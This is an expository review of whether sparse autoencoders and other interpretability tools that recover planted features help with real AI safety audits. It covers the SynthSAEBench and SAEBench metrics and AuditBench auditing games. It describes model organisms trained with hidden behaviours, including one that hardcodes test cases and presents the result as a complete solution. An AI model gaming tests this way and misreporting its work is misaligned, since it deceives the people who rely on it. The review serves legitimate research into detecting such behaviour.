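# Whether recovering planted concepts predicts usefulness on real AI safety tasks

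## What is planted, what is scored and what counts as useful

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network represents and computes by examining the numbers inside it as well as its outputs. People who work on AI safety want to use it to detect when a language model is deceiving its user, audit a model for a hidden aim before release, and find out why a model misbehaved. Many methods now exist for these tasks, but they are hard to compare because nobody has a list of the concepts that a large language model really represents, so nobody can mark a method's answers right or wrong.

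Researchers plant a feature, fault or behaviour in data or a model, so that they know what is there, and then check whether a method finds it. A recovery score measures how closely the method's output matches what they planted. The score's usefulness depends on whether methods that score well also help people solve real safety problems, and it is not obvious that they do.

Two experiments on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show the difficulty of predicting usefulness from the recovery of planted concepts. An SAE is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial data generated from 3,200 planted features. One kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave SAEs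 to an AI agent acting as an auditor, whose task was to discover behaviours that researchers had trained into language models. One of those models cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases and presenting the result as a complete solution. The SAE flagged a feature directly relevant to the cheating, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

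The two results came from different SAEs, so they are an illustration and not a controlled comparison. The near-perfect score also came from the easier of two settings. When Korznikov and colleagues made some features far rarer than others, as seems to happen in real models, TopK recovered 43%. Few studies have measured both recovery and usefulness on the same methods, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that each test one part of the link between them.

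### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token and layer it computes an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can be treated as a vector $h$. In the usual design, each layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Most interpretability tools read the residual stream at a middle layer.

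A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Most work assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation extends further along that direction the more strongly the feature is present. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $c_i$ its strength, then

$$h = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant offset and nearly all the $c_i$ are zero on any one input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark made of artificial activations, generate their data from this formula, so there it is true by construction. For a real language model it is a hypothesis.

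The sum can contain many more features than the space has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles, and the slight overlaps rarely do harm if features are rarely present together. This is called superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher, reproduces the standard demonstration, in which a tiny network must compress its input features into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features and then reconstruct them. When every input feature was always on, each feature the network kept had its own dimension, but when each was absent at least 80% of the time, no feature had a dimension to itself.

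Single neurons make poor units of explanation because of superposition. One neuron takes part in many feature directions, so it responds to several unrelated things. To find a feature, a method has to find its direction, and the directions overlap.

### The tools

The simplest tool needs labelled examples. A linear probe is a classifier of the form

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The experimenter collects activations from, say, honest and deceptive answers, and fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $p$ comes out high for the deceptive ones. The fitted $w$ is then a candidate direction for deception, though a probe will just as happily settle on anything else that happened to differ between the two sets.

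A difference-in-means direction comes from the same labelled examples without any fitting. It is the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones, $v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$. Projecting a new activation onto $v$ gives a detector that is often not much worse than a fitted probe.

Steering uses the same $v$ to change the model's behaviour. It adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model generates text, $h \to h + \alpha v$, so that the output shifts towards whatever $v$ encodes. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues built an "honesty" vector from pairs of honest and dishonest responses and added it at every token, hoping that the model would admit to its hidden behaviour.

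A sparse autoencoder does without labels. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list $f$ of mostly zero values, one for each latent (a learned unit), and its decoder multiplies each value by that latent's direction and adds up the results:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak values to zero. Training minimises $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda S(f)$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and $S$ penalises the use of many latents at once. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a label for it. The loss doesn't measure whether latents match the true features. Researchers hope that an SAE can rebuild activations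 from a handful of latents only if those latents match the features that generated the activations, and a test on planted features checks this directly.

Two further tools translate activations into vocabulary. A model chooses its next token by multiplying the final layer's vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which gives a score to every token. The logit lens applies $W_U$ to an earlier layer, as though the remaining layers were not there, and lists the tokens that come out on top. This works badly in early layers, where the model encodes things differently. The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces, inserts a correction:

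$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

with $J_\ell$ a matrix that records how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The top tokens are words that the activation tends, across many contexts, to make the model produce sooner or later. "Softmax" and "norm" are the model's usual rescaling steps.

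An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) scale each activation to match the length of the oracle's own activation at a placeholder token, then add it to that activation. They train the oracle to answer questions about system prompts, make yes-or-no classifications, and guess the text before or after the point the activation came from. In their leading example, a model has learned to give hints about a secret word without ever using it, and the oracle names the word from that model's activations. However, a correct answer may reveal nothing that reading the transcript would not, because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer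 from that text alone.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is an autoencoder that represents an activation with English text instead of a list of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. They reward the first model according to how well the second rebuilds the activation. This reward does not require the text to be readable or true, so they first train both models on ordinary summaries and then penalise drift. The descriptions still contain made-up details. For example, an NLA may report that a passage about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it does not.

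All of these are white-box tools, which means they read or change a model's internals. Black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. They include plain questioning, reading transcripts, and prefilling, where the auditor writes the start of the model's reply.

### What experimenters plant

The most complete ground truth involves no language model. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. They made each sample by switching every direction on with a probability of 0.00625, giving it a random strength and adding up those that were on, about 20 at a time. For each planted direction $f_i$ they then looked for the nearest latent:

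$$\text{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j),$$

where $d_j$ is now the direction of latent $j$, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here the experimenter knows every direction, and also every occasion on which it was active.

Bal's tiny network is one step closer to practice, because he planted the features in its inputs and let training determine how the network represented them. He fed 32 features of decreasing importance through 8 dimensions. The trained network dropped the 10 least important and represented the other 22. A method that found those 22 would have found every feature the network represented, so scoring it against the original 32 would have been unfair. In every richer setting too, the features a network represents can differ from the ones the experimenter planted.

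Other small networks carry a known algorithm or a known state of the world. A compiled transformer gets its weights from a program that translates a human-written algorithm into the network, so the experimenter knows which part does what. Board-game models learn from records of moves. The rules fix the position of every piece after each move, so researchers can test whether an SAE's latents correspond to squares and pieces. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) lists earlier work of this kind on Othello and chess. Unlike with a compiled transformer, the experimenter knows only the state of the board and not the network's computation, which may track the board in terms that no human player uses.

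Experimenters usually plant a fault in an image classifier by making an irrelevant visual property correlate with the correct answer in the training data. They then test whether an interpretability method exposes the shortcut the classifier has learned. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) also measures, before scoring the method, how much the trained model's answers change when the planted property changes. It uses this measured effect, not the correlation in the data, as the ground truth.

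The kind of planting closest to safety work is the model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a particular unusual or undesired behaviour. They may train it on conversations that show the behaviour, or on invented documents that describe a model behaving that way, and they often train it further not to disclose the behaviour. In an auditing game, people or AI agents who do not know the behaviour then try to find it. The game is only useful if the organism is well made. *How to train your model organism* (2026) requires that the model reliably show the behaviour when triggered and that it stay about as capable as the model it came from. The paper also tracks whether the activations still look natural, which the makers of several well-known organisms did not report.

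Across these settings, the more the planted case resembles a deployed language model, the less the experimenter knows about it. With artificial activations, the planted truth is a set of vectors, and recovery means finding vectors that closely match them. With a model organism, the planted truth is a sentence such as "gives only positive feedback to certain users", and recovery means that a judge, usually another language model, accepts the auditor's guess as a match. Nobody knows which directions inside the organism carry the behaviour. Both results are called recovering planted truth, but a method can do well at one without having been tested on the other.

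### Uplift, rank correlation and AUROC

Uplift is the gain in a person's or agent's task success from adding a tool. In Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing games, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool, an uplift of 22.5 percentage points. Uplift depends on what the agent could already do, so even an accurate tool has none if it reveals only what the agent would have found anyway.

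Spearman's ρ states how far two scores put the same items in the same order. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed), and without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ the number of items. If a recovery score ranks four SAEs 1, 2, 3, 4 and a benchmark ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8.

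The AUROC of a detector is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives two deceptive answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.5 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four deceptive-honest pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, which makes detectors easier to compare, but it can overstate how well a detector works when the false alarm rate must be very low.

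### From recovery to usefulness

The argument that a method is useful for safety work because it recovers planted features depends on five claims, each of which can be false even if the ones before it are true. The first is that the method recovers planted features. The second is that methods that recover them well also score well on the benchmarks researchers run on real models. The third is that a good benchmark score means the method has found features the real model uses. The fourth is that someone who has those features succeeds at a safety task more often. The fifth is that this person does better than they would with the alternative that takes the fewest resources.

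Cosine similarity compares directions in the decoder, but the encoder determines when a latent fires. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some latent matched it with a cosine of at least 0.90. Of the 22 features that a well-trained SAE recovered, two had a matching latent that never fired when the feature was present. The SAE was therefore useless as a monitor for those two features. The network was tiny and the count is small, so the proportion means little for a production model, but the example shows that a latent can match a feature's direction without detecting the feature.

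Benchmarks on real models cannot use planted directions, so they rely on proxy metrics, scores that stand in for a quality nobody can measure directly. One can test whether a proxy tracks recovery by rebuilding the benchmark on artificial data, where the planted directions are known. Chanin did this and included a perfect SAE, assembled by hand from the planted directions and their true activations. The perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on one widely used metric, which measures how well an SAE can remove a spurious association from a classifier.

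An SAE may also score well on benchmarks without finding real features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language-model activations while holding parts of them at, or close to, random starting values. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on how well labels predict when a latent fires, and 0.69 against 0.72 on classifying text from a few latents. On a test of editing facts, the two kinds were about level, at 0.73 against 0.72. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks train, notes that SAEs give plausible interpretations even of networks that have not yet learned anything. These scores therefore cannot establish whether trained SAEs find real features.

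A method that fails to recover planted features may still be useful on a real task. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test" because an SAE that fails on data built to fit its own assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model, where those assumptions may not hold. This argument is persuasive if the aim is to find the model's true features, but weaker if the aim is to get a job done. The partly random SAEs classified text nearly as well as the trained ones, and a direction that mixes several true features may still separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Failure to recover planted features therefore counts against a claim to have explained a model, but only a test on the task can show whether it also counts against using the method there.

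Even if the features are real, an auditor still has to draw the correct conclusion from them, and the auditor of the cheating programmer did not. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. Their agents sometimes hardly used a good tool, followed its false leads, or saw the right evidence without forming the right hypothesis. A more capable agent might close part of the gap, so a disappointing result in an auditing game partly reflects the auditor's ability.

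Success at finding planted behaviours may also not carry over to behaviours that arose on their own. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train the same harmless quirks into small models, and matched how strongly the models showed them. How easily white-box tools could read the quirks still varied widely with the training method. A tool's score in an auditing game therefore depends partly on the method used to train the target.

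Many of the remaining successes no longer count as useful when compared with the simplest alternative. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, makes this comparison a working rule: researchers first try prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and design something new only when these have failed. In AuditBench, one group of models was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. That large improvement is evidence that SAE features can guide an investigation, but the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when a second language model wrote varied openings for the target's replies, a form of prefilling that needs no access to the model's internals.

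Such comparisons require questions whose answers can be checked, but interpretability matters most for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model privately believed it was being tested. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ask an agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt will change a model's behaviour, and measure what SAEs, activation oracles and NLAs add to reading the transcript. On their main target model, the change in AUROC lay between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings, which is indistinguishable from zero. They concede that the task has no use in itself, since anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. But they argue that its questions have the same form as the ones nobody can check, so failure on the task is a bad sign for those questions too. The strength of this evidence depends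 on how much the two kinds of question overlap, which is hard to measure.

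## Measuring how well planted features are recovered

Planted data is older than the sparse autoencoder (SAE). By 2010, researchers in dictionary learning, the wider family of methods that includes SAEs, were generating it from random directions, much as Korznikov and colleagues did later. SAE researchers adopted this approach, but as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, they often planted fewer than ten features or used settings made for a single paper, so nobody could compare methods across papers.

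In 2024, two teams looked for known truths in trained networks instead. Adam Karvonen and co-workers trained SAEs on models of chess and Othello games and measured how well the latents matched facts about the board, such as a knight standing on f3. Aleksandar Makelov, George Lange and Neel Nanda used labelled examples to build a dictionary of features for a task in which the language model GPT-2 Small picks the right name to finish a sentence. SAEs also found interpretable features for this task, but editing them controlled the model's answers less well than editing the features built from labelled examples.

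A board position or a single task covers only part of what a network represents. SynthSAEBench returns to artificial activations, where the list of features is complete, and makes them larger and messier than in earlier work.

### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

The standard version plants 16,384 unit-length directions $d_i$ in a 768-dimensional space. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw them at random and then push them slightly apart. They are still crowded enough that the cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15.

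To generate a sample, the program first decides which features are on. It draws one random number $g_i$ per feature from a joint normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and switches feature $i$ on if its number exceeds a threshold:

$$z_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i), \ \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, so feature $i$ passes its threshold with probability $p_i$. The most common feature has $p_i = 0.4$ and a threshold of about 0.25, while the rarest has $p_i = 0.0005$ and a threshold of about 3.3. The frequencies between them follow a power law, as word frequencies do. Because the $g_i$ are correlated, some features tend to be active together.

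Each active feature then gets a strength,

$$c_i = z_i \cdot \max(0,\ \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i),$$

with $\varepsilon_i$ a standard normal draw and $\mu_i$ between 4 and 5.

The program next applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the 16,384 features. These sit in 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The program sets a child's strength to zero unless its parent is on, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". If several siblings are on at once, it keeps one at random. It then multiplies the remaining child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's average strength, so that a strong "dog" goes with a strong "golden retriever". These rules would make the deeper features too rare, so the program raises their initial probabilities.

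Finally, it adds everything up in the usual way, $a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$. About 34 features are on in an average sample. The SAE is trained only on $a$, using 200 million samples, and has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch because they assume that an SAE on a real language model always has fewer latents than the model has features.

### Scoring the match

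The main recovery score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairing $M$ that gives the highest total, and averages the absolute cosines:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} |w_j \cdot d_i|,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, and $L$ and $N$ are the numbers of latents and features.

Suppose the two features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and an SAE has latents $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0,1)$. The first latent has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with the two features, and the second has cosines of 0 and 1. Pairing them in order gives $0.8 + 1 = 1.8$, and pairing them crosswise gives $0.6 + 0 = 0.6$. MCC uses the pairing with the larger sum, so it is $1.8/2 = 0.9$.

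Uniqueness catches latents that crowd onto the same feature. It lets every latent pick its best-matching feature freely, $i^*(j) = \arg\max_i |w_j \cdot d_i|$, and divides the number of different features picked by the number of latents:

$$\text{Uniqueness} = \frac{|\{i^*(j) : j = 1,\dots,L\}|}{L}.$$

In the example, each latent best matches a different feature, so uniqueness is 1. If the first latent were $(0.6,0.8)$ instead, both latents would best match the second feature. Uniqueness would drop to 0.5, while MCC would fall only to 0.8.

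F1 concerns firing and not direction. It treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and combines precision $P$ (the share of firings that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose each of the original two latents fires whenever the activation has a positive component along its direction. Suppose also that, out of 100 samples, ten contain only the first feature, ten contain only the second, and the rest contain neither. The latent $(0.8,0.6)$ fires in all twenty samples that contain a feature. It catches every occurrence of the first feature, but half of its firings are false alarms, so its F1 is 0.67. The other latent has an F1 of 1, so the mean is 0.83. An SAE with an MCC of 0.9 can therefore contain a latent that is wrong half the times it fires.

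MCC pairs each latent with a different feature, so with 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, even a perfect score of 1 would leave 12,288 features without a latent of their own. Latents that recovered no features would still score above zero, because the space is so crowded that every direction overlaps slightly with some feature.

### Which SAEs recover most

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, with 15 to 45 latents active at a time and five random seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each latent, scored nearly the same. Matching Pursuit SAEs scored poorly on both measures but reconstructed the activations best.

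This order held when the experimenters changed the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the trees. But when they made each feature's strength vary widely, the plain SAE with a sparsity penalty had the best MCC, and they say they don't know why.

No SAE matched a linear probe trained on the planted labels. Probes for the 4,096 most common features reached a mean F1 of 0.974. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, since the experimenters tuned a threshold for each probe but counted an SAE latent as firing at any value above zero. Still, the probes show that the activations contain the information the SAEs fail to isolate.

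Matching Pursuit can reconstruct so well because it chooses its latents one after another. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder, $r_0 = a$, picks the latent $l$ with the largest projection onto the remainder, and subtracts that projection:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_l \cdot r_t)\, w_l.$$

Matching Pursuit then repeats this on what is left. Because the planted directions overlap, the remainder contains much accidental interference between features. Training rewards only making the remainder small, so each further latent can reduce it without pointing along any planted feature. To test this explanation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, which increases the interference. Matching Pursuit's reconstructions improved while its MCC and F1 fell, whereas the other SAEs' reconstructions got worse. Since only the amount of overlap changed, this is good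 evidence that Matching Pursuit was fitting the overlaps.

Matryoshka SAEs get the opposite result from an extra demand during training. The first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. The loss adds up the four errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{128,\,512,\,2048,\,4096\}} \|a - \hat a_m\|^2 .$$

Matryoshka SAEs help when features form a hierarchy. An ordinary SAE can use one fewer active latent by building the "dog" direction into its "golden retriever" latent and leaving the "dog" latent off for retrievers. The reconstruction is just as good, but the "dog" latent now misses some dogs, which researchers call feature absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE, a "dog" latent among the first 128 has to fire for retrievers too, because those 128 latents must reconstruct the input without the "golden retriever" latent. The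 drawback is that the early latents contribute to four reconstructions at once, so they cannot specialise in the full one.

Researchers can always measure an SAE's reconstruction error on a real model. On this benchmark, the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error was one of the worst at recovering features.

### The ranking changes with the planted data

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran their own planted test in *Beyond SAEs* and got a different order. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time, and gave each SAE as many latents as there were features. They also varied the feature frequencies from equal to a steep power law. These variations gave 16 settings, all without hierarchy or correlations among the features. The table gives the average cosine after one-to-one matching, which is called MCC in SynthSAEBench.

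| Method | 3,072 features, equally common | 6,144, equally common | 9,216, equally common | 3,072, steep power law | 12,288, steep power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE (ReLU) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| BatchTopK | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
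| ConSDL | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

With few, equally common features, Matching Pursuit recovers nearly everything and Matryoshka trails. When feature frequencies follow a steep power law, Matching Pursuit's score falls to about the level of total failure. Unequal frequencies cannot fully explain why the two papers disagree, because Matching Pursuit still led by 0.93 to 0.78 with 3,072 features at the same power-law exponent that SynthSAEBench uses. The most likely causes are therefore the hierarchy and the shortage of latents, but neither paper separates their effects. Training may also matter, because Choi and colleagues trained on a million samples five times over, in total a fortieth of what SynthSAEBench uses. Some of the low scores for large dictionaries may therefore come from SAEs that needed more data.

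The last row is the method that Choi and colleagues propose. ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning) drops the encoder. For every activation $x$ it searches for the best set of strengths $s$ under the current dictionary $W$,

$$\min_{s \ge 0}\ \tfrac12 \|x - W s - b\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j s_j ,$$

then refits the strengths without the penalty and discourages near-duplicate latents from firing together. It recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

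In a related experiment, Choi and colleagues kept the directions of trained SAEs fixed and recomputed only the strengths by search, which shows how much of the error comes from the encoder. For the plain SAE with 3,072 equally common features, the correlation between true and estimated strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For the TopK SAE with 9,216 features, which had found hardly any of the directions, it stayed at 0.05. A poor F1 can therefore come from bad directions or from a weak encoder with good directions, and only the second problem can be fixed after training.

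### Is the benchmark a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE which fails on their planted data is very unlikely to work on a language model. This assumes that the planted data is at least as easy as real activations in every respect that matters. The data is easier in that it is linear, but it may well be harder because its features are more crowded. For random directions, the overlap between nearest neighbours grows roughly with $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$, where $N$ is the number of features and $D$ the number of dimensions, so adding a dimension reduces the overlap far more than adding a feature increases it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a billion features in a model with 2,000 dimensions would produce about the benchmark's overlap of 0.15, and that even ten trillion features in 6,000 dimensions would stay below 0.1. A large current model could thus be less crowded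 than the test. However, real features probably don't point in random directions, and related ones may lie much closer together than random ones would. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also list as a limitation that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, the correlations or the hierarchy.

Matching Pursuit fails on SynthSAEBench, but its results on real networks are mixed. Choi and colleagues also tested it on real networks by classifying inputs from the few latents that best separate each class. On two language models it came last of seven methods, as SynthSAEBench would suggest, with an AUROC of 0.67 from the single best latent against 0.70 to 0.75 for the others. On two vision models, using the best five latents, it came first. Failure on SynthSAEBench is therefore a reasonable sign that a method will do badly on language models, but it doesn't reliably predict how SAEs perform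 in general.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also go a little too far when they conclude that the bottleneck is in SAEs and their training rather than in the linear hypothesis. People often excuse the failures of SAEs on language models by supposing that features there are not really linear, yet in this experiment SAEs also fail on linear data. That result shows that SAEs have a problem of their own, but it doesn't rule out a second problem in language models.

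Researchers also disagree about what happens when an SAE has too few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the shortage pushes the SAE to blend several features into one latent, because blending lowers the squared error. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove the seemingly opposite result that a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common true features, and recovers more of them as it grows. The theorem assumes that the data are sparse sums of directions, that the number of active latents is about right, and that the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the best possible. A trained SAE may not meet the last condition, so both positions can be right.

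Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on SAEs for two text-embedding models (which turn a passage into a single vector). About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 latents. This fits the theory, but these models have no planted features to check against, so the result shows only that the features are stable across SAE sizes.

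Stability across random seeds is imperfect evidence that a method has recovered the planted features. In Choi and colleagues' planted tests, methods whose dictionaries agreed more across seeds also tended to recover the planted features better, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Yet in one setting with 3,072 features, two Matching Pursuit runs scored 0.60 for agreement with each other but only 0.25 for matching the planted features, because they had learned similar incorrect features.

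### What success and failure say about usefulness

If small dictionaries find the common features first, the features they miss are the rare ones. This matters for safety work because a feature for deliberate deception is presumably rare in ordinary text. An average over thousands of latents is weak evidence of whether an SAE has the one latent an auditor needs.

However, an SAE that recovers features imperfectly can still be useful for forming hypotheses, even when it is too inaccurate for monitoring. Suppose a latent has a precision and a recall of 0.88 for a feature that is on in 1% of samples. An analyst who reads its strongest examples will mostly see samples that contain the feature, and will probably guess what the latent stands for. But if the feature turns up only once in 100,000 deployed samples and the false-alarm rate stays the same, a monitor based on the latent will raise about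 140 false alarms for each true one. When labels exist, the results on planted data favour a probe anyway.

Passing a planted-feature test tells us less about a method than failing it does, because the test is a minimum requirement and passing doesn't show that the method is useful. The best example is ConSDL, since Choi and colleagues measured the same methods on planted features and on real models. ConSDL recovered planted features almost perfectly, while TopK recovered far less in most planted settings. But on 113 text-classification tasks, ConSDL's five best latents gave an AUROC of 0.78 on the language model Pythia-160M and 0.79 on GPT-2 Small, and TopK reached 0.80 on both.

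Both language models are small, and this kind of classification needs only a few latents that separate the classes, so a better dictionary might still help with larger models or other tasks. ConSDL did improve agreement between training runs, which averaged 0.84 across the four language and vision models. The next best method was Matching Pursuit, at 0.82, but its runs had earlier produced similar wrong answers.

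Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, used planted features for a narrower purpose. They train one dictionary for several language models, so that a label written for a latent in one model also applies in the others. To test whether sharing a dictionary loses features, they planted 512 concepts in three synthetic models with 256, 192 and 128 dimensions, and compared the shared dictionary with separate SAEs whose latents they matched afterwards. Over five random seeds, the shared dictionary recovered as many concepts as the matched SAEs (a ratio of 1.000), and the narrowest model benefited from the pooling.

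This settles the worry for models built to contain the same concepts. It is still unclear whether real models share concepts, and the results there are more mixed. The shared dictionary reconstructed four language models nearly as well as separate SAEs did. But when Ognev and colleagues scored how each latent relates to a model's inputs and outputs, the scores correlated across models at only about 0.5, and they conclude that the functional match is partial. They also warn that a system could do well on all their measures even if its labels failed to carry over.

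### Do the results transfer to language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to SAEs on real language models, because five patterns known from real models reappear in data with planted features. Matryoshka SAEs outperform other SAEs despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but perform worse than the others. Supervised probes outperform SAEs. Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform about equally well.

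Two of these patterns are weak evidence because they would probably appear on badly designed data too. A method with labels usually beats one without, and almost any imperfect detector finds more true cases and raises more false alarms when it fires more often. The patterns for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are stronger evidence, because ranking the methods by reconstruction would give the opposite order. But all five were known before the benchmark existed, and the claim rests on a resemblance between patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not report a correlation between an SAE type's score on planted data and its score on a language model.

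The comparison also depends on the quality of SAEBench, the suite of tests for SAEs on language models that produced the Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit patterns. SAEBench consists of proxy metrics. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their benchmark partly because SAEBench scores vary so much between runs that they hide small differences. Chanin has since found that only some of its metrics follow true recovery. On tests of the same kind, SAEs with parts frozen near random values score almost as well as trained ones. Reproducing SAEBench's ranking therefore shows that a planted benchmark agrees with another indirect measure, not that it predicts success at a task.

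Classification results from a second group, Choi and colleagues, provide a partial check. Matching Pursuit did worst on both of their language models, which is consistent with the SynthSAEBench results. Matryoshka showed no advantage over TopK. Its best single latent scored 0.72 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.72 and 0.75 for TopK.

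## Whether standard benchmark scores follow recovery

Researchers usually judge a new kind of SAE by its scores on *SAEBench*. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled its eight tests and ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds. People often take a high score as a sign that an SAE has found the model's real features. Chanin checked this assumption for three of the tests by rebuilding them on planted data.

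### What the SAEBench tests measure

Before SAEBench, most researchers compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. SAEBench measures this by running the language model on the reconstruction instead of the original activation and recording how well it predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

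Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction error, $H^*$ is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its error when zeros replace it. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the prediction error unchanged. In principle, an SAE with unlimited latents could score 1 without explaining anything, by giving each activation its own latent. Most of the other tests therefore use concepts that people have labelled.

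Sparse probing measures whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, such as French text. It picks the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, fits a linear probe on those latents alone, and reports the probe's accuracy on new text. SAEBench uses $k$ values of 1, 2 and 5. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes each probe more carefully.

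Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. For example, the training biographies include only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier relies on gender as well as profession. The test sets the $N$ latents most closely tied to gender to zero and measures accuracy on a balanced set of biographies:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

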